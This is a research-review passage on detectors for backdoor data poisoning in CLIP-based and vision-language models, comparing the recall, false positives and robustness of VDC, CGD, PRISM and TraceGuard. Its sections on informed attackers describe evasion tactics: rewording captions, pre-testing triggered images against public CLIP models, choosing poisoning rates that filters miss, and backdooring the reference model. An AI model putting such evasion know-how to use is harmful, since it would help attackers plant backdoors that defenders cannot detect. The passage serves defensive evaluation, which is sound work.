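VDC's recall and false positive rate were nearly the same at the two poisoning rates because it judges each image separately. Detectors that compare images with the rest of the dataset are less predictable. SPECTRE, which looks for outliers in the suspect model's internal representations, had 77.20% recall and 22.29% false positives at the higher poisoning rate, but 98.11% recall and 5.91% false positives at the lower one. Applying the formula above to such a detector requires rates measured at the poisoning rate in question.

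### Flags in a clean dataset

CGD, the repair method of Xu and colleagues, always flags between 10% and 20% of a dataset because it takes the most suspicious tenth under each of two scores. If the scores were unrelated, it would flag 1 − 0.9² = 19%, or 9,500 images in an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 training set. The number of flagged images is therefore almost useless for telling whether a dataset is poisoned.

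VDC has no such quota. Its false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was the same under all six triggers, so it should flag a little under 3% of the images in a clean copy of the dataset.

Li and colleagues tested their filter, TraceGuard, directly on datasets without poisoned examples. As an earlier section mentioned, it removed 5% to 10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of a mixture. The mixture held equal numbers of examples from four sources, but the losses were very uneven:

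| Source within the mixture | Share removed |
| --- | --- |
| Conceptual Captions | 41.42% |
| CIRR | 25.77% |
| COCO, training part | 7.07% |
| COCO, validation part | 5.73% |

When TraceGuard filtered Conceptual Captions alone, it removed only 5.00%. The difference probably arises because TraceGuard ranks examples against one another. Web captions often fit their pictures loosely, which is normal among other web captions but unusual beside COCO's literal descriptions. After filtering, Conceptual Captions made up about 18% of the mixture instead of 25%. A defender who filters several sources together could therefore change what the model learns, even if the filter removes no attacks.

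In the clean datasets, a flag was not more trustworthy when several features supported it. Agreement between features may indicate that an example is unusual, but not why. In Conceptual Captions alone, TraceGuard removed 43.46% of the examples that ranked in the most suspicious tenth on at least three of its six features, though all of them were clean. In COCO's validation set, it removed only 2.82% of such examples, compared with 5.45% of those that ranked in the top tenth on none.

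### Two older filters on nineteen attacks

The strong results for VDC come from its designers, who tested triggers on images with false class labels. Li and colleagues reran VDC, along with plain CLIPScore filtering, on the 19 attack configurations they used for TraceGuard. Most of these attacks are newer than VDC. The table gives the average results for each kind of model under attack.

| Model under attack | Configurations | VDC, recall | VDC, false positives | CLIPScore, recall | CLIPScore, false positives |
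| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches images with text | 8 | 75.1% | 32.0% | 65.6% | 4.6% |
| Generates text about images | 9 | 22.7% | 15.3% | 16.1% | 4.6% |
| Image encoder | 2 | 43.0% | 22.0% | 12.3% | 4.3% |
| All | 19 | 46.90% | 23.04% | 36.54% | 4.55% |

VDC has higher recall than the CLIPScore filter, but it also discards five times as many clean examples. Removing examples at random would give a recall equal to the false positive rate, so recall minus the false positive rate is a fairer measure of how well a filter detects backdoored images. This difference averages 24 percentage points for VDC and 32 for CLIPScore, which takes much less compute. VDC did worse than random removal on five of the 19 configurations.

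The CLIPScore filter found at least 93% of the poisoned examples in six configurations and at most 27% in the other 13, so its average describes none of the individual attacks well. The filter's false positive rates were all between 3.5% and 5.2%, which suggests that the rerun removed the lowest-scoring 5% of each dataset.

Part of VDC's poor performance was predictable, because it checks for contradictions between picture and text, and many of the newer attacks avoid them. It found 14% of the poisoned examples in Shadowcast, none in MP-Nav and 8% in the clean-label attack CBV. Its recall was mostly high where the captions plainly contradict the pictures, at 98.40% for the patch attack and 99.20% for MM-Poison.

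The false positives need another explanation, because they concern clean examples. They depend mainly on the dataset:

| Dataset | VDC's false positive rate |
| --- | --- |
| Conceptual Captions (five tests) | 31.0% to 31.1% |
| COCO, alone or with a question-answering set (four tests) | 10.0% to 10.7% |
| CIRR (one test) | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (two tests) | 24.0% to 25.2% |

VDC's questions were designed for class names. A web caption may mention an occasion or a place that the picture doesn't show, so a question about it can get the answer "no" even if nobody tampered with the pair. The texts in CIRR are even less suitable for such questions because they describe how one picture should differ from another.

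This cannot explain the result on CIFAR-10, where the text is essentially a class name and VDC's designers measured 2.75%. Clean images with correct class names should give roughly the same result in both papers, so the ninefold difference suggests that the rerun used VDC differently, perhaps with other questions or another question-answering model. The results for the targeted attack on Conceptual Captions also suggest this. CLIPScore found every poisoned example there, so the mismatches were easy to detect, but VDC's recall of 32% was no better than chance.

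The rerun is therefore good evidence that VDC misses attacks with plausible text, but weak evidence about its false alarms on ordinary labelled images. Someone with such a dataset could measure the false-alarm rate directly by running VDC on a few hundred images with trusted labels.

### When twelve missed images are enough

The number of poisoned images a filter can safely miss depends on the attack. Zhu and colleagues filtered CIFAR-10 with each of several detectors, then trained new models on the images each one kept. One of the detectors, SCAn, tests whether the images in a class look like a mixture of two groups. The next table converts recall into the number of poisoned images missed out of 4,500.

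| Detector | Trigger | Poisoned images missed | Attack success after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VDC | Trojan pattern | 3 | 4.41% |
| STRIP | Trojan pattern | 12 | 81.38% |
| SCAn | Faint stripes | 24 | 20.11% |
| SPECTRE | Noise that differs by image | 115 | 4.77% |
| SCAn | Translucent cartoon | 293 | 32.21% |
| SCAn | Warping | 408 | 5.17% |

The Trojan pattern attack still worked 81% of the time after STRIP found 99.73% of the poisoned images. SCAn found only 90.93% of the warped images, but that attack largely failed. These appear to be single training runs, so the 81% may be partly luck. But the triggers clearly differ in how many poisoned images they need to work. With no filter, 450 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 99.99% for the Trojan pattern and 13.18% for warping.

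The clearest evidence comes from ToxicTextCLIP, the caption-based attack on which TraceGuard failed. Li and colleagues trained the same model on five versions of the dataset:

| Examples removed | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 81.16% |
| Those that TraceGuard selected | 91.72% |
| Only the poisoned examples among them | 78.98% |
| The same number of random clean examples | 94.42% |
| All poisoned examples | 1.55% |

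The filters' recall figures are consistent with a total of 900 poisoned examples. TraceGuard missed about 78 of them, which is less than 0.1% of the data. The third and fifth rows differ only in those examples, so the missed examples account for almost the entire attack.

The differences in the second and fourth rows are too small to show that removing clean examples strengthens the attack. Each figure comes from one training run, and without a filter the same attack succeeded 93.1% of the time in the main experiment but 81.16% here. TokenSwap, an attack on models that write captions, varied even more. With TraceGuard, its success rate was 39.2% in the main experiment and 6.27% in this one.

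Overall recall can also hide an attack that the filter misses completely. In one test, the team put 600 poisoned examples from four attacks into a dataset of 100,000. With equal numbers from each attack, TraceGuard's overall recall was 70.17%, but it found only 0.67% of the BadCLIP++ examples. In another mixture, overall recall rose to 85.50%, mainly because there were fewer BadCLIP++ examples, even though the filter found none of them.

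In the main experiment, TraceGuard found every example poisoned by BadCLIP++. In a separate series with resampled data, it found none of them at any of four poisoning rates below 5%. It still removed 10% of the dataset each time, and a defender would have had no way of knowing that all the removed examples were clean.

### A lost example and a refused request

A false alarm removes one clean example from the training set, and the rest of the data usually makes up for it, as it did when VDC filtered CIFAR-10. False alarms do more harm when they are concentrated in one group of images. CLIP might flag all the correctly labelled photographs of an unusual kind of road sign, and a model trained without those photographs may not recognise the sign.

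Accuracy can drop after filtering even without false alarms. When Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned examples of Shadowcast, accuracy on clean inputs fell from 90.17% to 69.50%. With TraceGuard, which also removed clean examples, it was 72.00%. The model had apparently learned something useful from the poisoned examples along with the attack.

A deployed detector with a false positive rate of 4% rejects one in 25 requests with clean images, so a camera that sends 30 frames a second triggers more than one false alarm every second. The harm depends on how the system can respond. A person can check an image rejected by a photo-sorting service, but not one rejected by a car approaching a junction. PRISM replaces the rejected prediction with CLIP's, so its false rejections do harm only when CLIP is wrong.

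A few missed training images may be too few to create a backdoor, but a single image missed while the model is in use can be a successful attack. The attacker can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 96% chance of detection, the chance that at least one of 17 gets through is 1 − 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%. Real attempts are not independent, and the attacker can benefit from this by reusing any picture that has already passed.

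A defender filtering training data can therefore often choose a low threshold and accept many false alarms. In a live service, a low threshold burdens ordinary users, while a high one encourages attackers to keep trying, so the detector must be much more accurate to be worth using.

### Figures worth reporting

Reporting recall and the false positive rate separately for each trigger would remove most of the ambiguity in the accuracy figures. Both should be measured at a threshold that a defender could set without knowing the attack. Readers could then calculate precision for the poisoning rate they expect, provided recall and the false positive rate don't change with it. If they might change, as with SPECTRE and TraceGuard, the paper needs results at several poisoning rates, including zero.

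Confirming a low false positive rate also requires a large test. If a detector raises no false alarms on the 10,000 clean test images of CIFAR-10, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, using the usual 95% upper limit of 3/n for n images without an error. With 300 poisoned examples among 3 million, that is three times the rate at which a flag is as likely to be right as wrong.

The most important test of a training filter is how a model behaves after training on the data the filter keeps. A paper should report that model's attack success rate and clean accuracy over several training runs, and compare them with the results of training with no filter and with every poisoned example removed. The second comparison shows how much of the remaining attack success comes from poisoned examples the filter missed. Li and colleagues report both comparisons over three runs, but only for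 three of their 19 configurations.

A deployed detector's recall should count only the triggered images that fool the suspect model, since the others do no harm. The paper should also state what happens to a flagged image and how often that response is wrong when the image is clean.

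## Informed attackers and unreliable reference models

A detector's recall and false positive rates apply only to the conditions it was tested under. In most of the tests so far, the attacks predated the detector, and the reference model was clean and performed fairly well on the task. A real attacker can read the detector's paper and download its code. The defender may also have a task on which CLIP performs very poorly, and the copy of CLIP may itself be backdoored.

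### Attacks designed with the detector in mind

CGD sorts training images with one score from CLIP and another from the suspect model. Xu and colleagues tested it against attackers who know the method and can see the whole dataset. These attackers choose the poisoned examples but do not control the training.

In one attack, the labels were correct and the trigger was fainter and less consistent than usual, so that the suspect model would learn it more slowly. Three versions of this attack succeeded 91.1% to 100% of the time without a defence and 1.0% to 2.4% of the time after CGD. Many poisoned examples escaped the sorting, but most of these contained little of the trigger. CGD found and unlearned most of those with a strong trigger.

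The other attack tried to confuse CLIP by mixing two classes in one picture and labelling it as a third. CLIP was unsure only about which of the two classes was right. A picture that is half stop sign and half warning sign still gets a low probability for "speed limit". The two versions of this attack succeeded 85.0% and 77.7% of the time without a defence, and 0.3% and 1.2% after CGD.

Both attacks adapt older ones, and neither optimises its images directly against CGD's scores. The 2.4% is therefore the best result from a few reasonable attempts, and a more determined attacker might do better. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive poisoning can violate the assumptions behind their guarantee about the sorting.

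Li and colleagues ran a more demanding test of TraceGuard, the filter that compares examples across a dataset. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the method and the same CLIP encoders. They then altered the poisoned images, varied the wording of the captions, or did both. The table gives averages over three training runs for two of the three attacks they adapted.

| Attack | What the attacker changed | Recall | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, TraceGuard |
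| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadCLIP++ | Nothing | 100% | 87.40% | 4.20% |
| BadCLIP++ | Images | 99.67% | 8.80% | 9.40% |
| BadCLIP++ | Wording (four versions) | 100% | 87.33% | 9.00% |
| BadCLIP++ | Images and wording (four versions) | 1.00% | 8.07% | 10.20% |
| Text-guided | Nothing | 100% | 26.46% | 1.55% |
| Text-guided | Wording (two versions) | 12.67% | 33.88% | 16.49% |
| Text-guided | Images and wording (two versions) | 12.67% | 19.08% | 11.88% |

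The fourth row is less convincing support than it seems for the theory behind TraceGuard, which is that hiding the shared pattern weakens the attack. In the second row, changing only the images weakened BadCLIP++ just as much, although TraceGuard still found nearly all the examples. The attack may therefore have weakened because of this particular way of altering images, and another way of hiding the pattern might weaken it less.

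The text-guided attack shows that evasion can take little effort. Using two versions of the wording lowered recall to 12.67%. The success rate without a filter varied too much between runs (a standard deviation of 19 percentage points) to tell whether this made the attack stronger or weaker. Changing the images as well left recall exactly the same, so TraceGuard had probably been relying on the repeated phrase.

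An attacker can also choose how many examples to plant, and could exploit the low poisoning rates at which TraceGuard missed BadCLIP++. With the concept-guided attack, TraceGuard failed at a high rate instead. Its recall was 100% at a poisoning rate of 10% but 3.38% at 20%, where the attack still succeeded 90.35% of the time after filtering. Someone who runs TraceGuard on their own copy of the data could find such poisoning rates by trial and error.

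PRISM, which checks predictions while a model is in use, has a different weakness, which is text in the image. When Xu and colleagues printed the name of the target class on the pictures, CLIP alone chose that class 60.1% of the time, up from 0.2%, and attack success under PRISM rose from 1.3% to 15.6%. PRISM was less affected, probably because half of its score comes from comparing the image with earlier images of the class, and a cat with "plane" written on it does not look much like earlier planes. Xu and colleagues left out triggers that add visual features of the target class, because these change what the picture shows, but a real attacker could still use them.

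### Testing images in advance

Anyone can download the usual CLIP models, so an attacker can run the detector before submitting any images. Suppose a detector flags 95% of the images with a certain trigger. The attacker prepares 2,000 such images, runs the detector on them and submits only the 100 that pass. The detector's recall on the submitted images is zero, although its published recall of 95% was correct. An attacker can also use the model's weights to calculate how to change an image to improve its score.

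This works best when the score depends only on the submitted example and public models, as with a fixed cut-off on the similarity between image and caption. It is harder when the score also depends on something the attacker cannot see. CGD uses ranks within the dataset and the suspect model's early behaviour, so the attacker would need most of the data and a similar model to predict its decisions. PRISM's thresholds depend on which images other people have sent, although an attacker of a live service needs only one image to pass.

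Keeping the choice of CLIP model secret may help less than it seems. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes a single perturbation that misleads different CLIP models on different kinds of images and tasks. The perturbation doesn't need a backdoor to cause errors, so it isn't a test of any detector discussed here. But it suggests that an attacker who prepares images on one CLIP model has some chance of misleading another.

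### House numbers and other unfamiliar pictures

Xu and colleagues tested CGD on 17 datasets with three attacks: a blended picture, the colour-reducing attack BPP, and the clean-label attack CTRL. In 49 of the 51 combinations, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time after the repair. Both exceptions were BPP attacks. One succeeded 12.4% of the time on pet breeds, which CLIP recognises well, and the other succeeded 100% of the time on the house numbers of SVHN, where CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is only 13.4%.

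The other two attacks on SVHN fell to 0.1% and 8.6% because the suspect model's score was enough to find their examples. BPP is one of several attacks that add noisy examples to the training set to keep the model from learning the trigger as a shortcut. The suspect model's score is less useful against these attacks, so CGD depends on CLIP, which could barely recognize the digits.

The relevant measure is how far CLIP's accuracy is above guessing. On SVHN, which has ten classes, guessing would give 10%. On Country211, the task is to identify which of 211 countries a photograph was taken in. CLIP's accuracy there is only 17.2%, but this is 36 times the rate of guessing, and no attack succeeded more than 9.7% of the time. PCAM, a medical dataset with two classes, fits the same pattern. The table shows how BPP performed when Xu and colleagues replaced the original CLIP with versions trained on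 other data.

| Dataset | Version of CLIP | CLIP accuracy | BPP success after CGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | Original | 13.4% | 100% |
| SVHN | LAION-400M | 27.7% | 15.2% |
| SVHN | LAION-2B | 38.8% | 2.6% |
| PCAM | Original | 52.3% | 69.5% |
| PCAM | BiomedCLIP | 60.1% | 15.8% |
| PCAM | PubMedCLIP | 62.7% | 6.1% |

A small gain in accuracy made a large difference. A defender without verified data can look for a suitable version by comparing each version's predictions with the suspect dataset's labels, since a few per cent of false labels hardly affect the comparison. But a more competent model is not necessarily safer. For example, an outsider could cheaply have planted images in LAION-400M.

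Xu and colleagues also weakened CLIP by adding random noise to its outputs. CGD still kept the success rate of every attack at 5% or less when CLIP's accuracy had fallen to 11.6% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on TinyImageNet. However, accuracy on clean images fell as CLIP got weaker.

This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and TinyImageNet has 200, so even the weakened CLIP was 12 to 15 times as accurate as guessing. Random noise also spreads errors over all the images, whereas a model that hasn't learned a task tends to repeat the same mistake, such as classifying most sevens as ones. If the attacker's false label matches such a mistake, CLIP's score cannot reveal that the label is false.

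### The same filter with five encoders

TraceGuard depends on which examples CLIP places close together, although it never uses CLIP to predict a class. Li and colleagues repeated their 19 tests with four other pairs of image and text encoders, without changing any settings. The first two columns of figures are averages over the 19 attack configurations, and the others give recall for single attacks.

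| Encoder | Recall | False positive rate | BadCLIP++ | C² Attack | Shadowcast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 98.4% | 5.4% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.4% | 5.3% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72.4% | 6.4% | 1% | 99.6% | 3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.3% | 12.7% | 61.7% | 20% | 100% |
| SigLIP Base | 28.1% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 0% | 100% |

TraceGuard works far better with the default encoder than with any of the others, though the default is not an especially strong model. If TraceGuard's rules suited CLIP-like encoders in general, some of the others would probably come close. The rules, thresholds and list of removal shares probably fit the default encoder on these 19 datasets better than they would fit new data, so the average recall of 98.4% is a less reliable guide to how TraceGuard would do elsewhere.

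A defender also cannot predict from a reference model's general quality which attacks it will detect. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are both OpenAI models, but one detects all of BadCLIP++ and none of C² Attack, while the other does nearly the reverse.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

A competent reference model can still have its own weaknesses. For example, Huang and colleagues found repeated birthday-cake pictures in Conceptual Captions. They computed a trigger pattern from their own model, which was trained on that dataset, and it worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images. The pattern from a public OpenCLIP model, trained on a larger dataset called CC12M, worked on 98.92%.

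High success rates alone don't prove a backdoor, because an optimised pattern can also mislead a model that has none. Huang and colleagues offer better evidence, reporting that they recovered the birthday cake itself from both models. A detector that uses such a model is affected in the same way whether or not someone planted the pictures, and the data alone may not show whether anyone did.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, report what they call a natural backdoor feature in OpenAI's own CLIP. They searched for and found a vector that, when inserted before the first word of a text, makes the text encoder ignore everything else. When they used the vector with an image generator that relies on this encoder, very different descriptions all produced nearly the same picture.

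This matters less for screening images. The vector lies in the text encoder and need not correspond to any word. The defender usually writes the detector's class sentences, so someone who can only send images cannot insert the vector. Wang and colleagues compare it to a universal adversarial perturbation, which is a weakness of ordinary models.

AMDET tests text encoders for planted backdoors. On 3,600 models, half of them backdoored, it reached about 92% precision and 89% recall. It compares the model under test with an anchor that is assumed to be clean, either OpenAI's CLIP or an earlier version of the same model family. It therefore can't establish that OpenAI's CLIP is clean, and it doesn't look for image triggers.

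### When someone has poisoned the reference model

Xu and colleagues planted a patch backdoor in CLIP and used the backdoored CLIP in both of their defences. The suspect model also had a patch backdoor. The table gives the attack's success rate on the suspect model.

| Backdoor in CLIP | CGD | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Different trigger | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Same trigger, different target | 0.0% | 0.0% |
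| Same trigger, same target | 0.1% | 100% |

The last row shows the difference between a method that also measures the suspect model's behaviour and one that relies on CLIP to assess it. Suppose both models have learned to answer "speed limit" when the yellow square is present. CLIP then gives the mislabelled stop sign a high probability of "speed limit", so its score looks normal. But CGD also marks an image as triggered if the suspect model learned it unusually quickly. The yellow square is very easy to learn, so the image still goes into the triggered subset.

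CGD's repair step also trains the model to match CLIP on the triggered images, which in this case pushes it towards "speed limit". The repair still worked, so relearning and unlearning must have been enough for this trigger. CGD also did not transfer CLIP's own backdoor to the repaired model, where CLIP's trigger succeeded at most 0.6% of the time.

This protection probably does not extend to every attack. When Xu and colleagues sorted images with the suspect model's score alone, fixed triggers such as the patch succeeded 1.0% of the time after the repair. Clean-image attacks succeeded 38.7% of the time, and attacks with triggers that vary by image succeeded even more often. A matching backdoor in CLIP would make the other score useless, so the defense could do similarly poorly against those attacks. The three tests with a backdoored CLIP used only the simple patch.

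A detector that relies on CLIP alone has no second score to use when CLIP fails. PRISM uses the suspect model only for its prediction, so it accepts the image if both models predict "speed limit". A filter based on image-caption similarity would fail in the same way. The outcome is less clear for the prompt-tuned detectors of Stein and colleagues, because a backdoored encoder might even make the trigger's trace larger, though not necessarily in the direction the detector has learned.

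PRISM's 0.0% in the third row may also be too favourable. If the suspect model outputs "speed limit" and the backdoored CLIP prefers "warning", PRISM may replace one wrong label with the other. The measured rate counts only predictions of the suspect model's target, so this would be recorded as a successful defence.

Xu and colleagues argue that a matching pair of backdoors requires an attacker to compromise two separate supply chains, which is much harder than an ordinary attack. This argument is fair for OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is not public. It is weaker when the reference model and the suspect model both learn from web pictures, because the same planted images could reach both. A natural backdoor could also save an attacker from planting half of the pair, if its target is one of the classes in the task.

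For this case, they propose a "trust chain", which uses one trusted model to establish trust in others. The defender still needs one model known to be clean.

### Asking several models

An alternative is to use several reference models and hope that they don't all fail together. Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, tried this on face recognition, where a trigger can be as ordinary as makeup. They showed each picture to five commercial vision-language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked them to look for stickers, unnatural cosmetics, noise or other alterations. They counted a picture as poisoned if at least three models reported something suspicious.

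The reported accuracy is 100% on a test of 100 pictures from each of three datasets. Of these, 10% to 17% were poisoned, so there were at most 51 poisoned pictures in all. With no misses among 51, the true miss rate could still be about 6%. The prompt also said to look for makeup and patches, the kinds of trigger used in the test.

Voting helps most when the models make their mistakes independently. If each of five models is wrong about 10% of pictures, and their errors are independent, at least three are wrong about the same picture only 0.9% of the time. If all five are wrong about the same pictures, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single model. Two of the five models in this test came from OpenAI, and *X-Transfer Attacks* suggests that CLIP models from different sources share weaknesses too.

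TraceGuard's results with five encoders give a better idea of what a group of encoders might achieve, although Li and colleagues didn't combine them. In 18 of the 19 configurations, at least one of the four alternative encoders found 89% or more of the poisoned examples. TraceGuard would therefore miss few poisoned examples if it removed every example it flagged with any encoder. But in the test with MP-Nav, OpenCLIP alone would have caused it to discard 53.3% of the clean examples. Requiring three of the five encoders to agree would avoid most such losses, but it would miss all of MP-Nav's poisoned examples, because only two encoders exposed any.

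The evidence for PRISM is more limited because Xu and colleagues tested six reference models only one at a time, though they kept attack success below 10% with each. Their results show that a defender can replace the reference model, for example after learning that it has a backdoor, but not how much a second model would help while the first one's backdoor is still unknown. In principle, the second model's prediction on a triggered image should differ from the one shared by CLIP and the suspect model, unless the second model has learned the same trigger and target. The best candidates are encoders trained on different data and in different ways, which agree well enough on broad categories to make the comparison possible.
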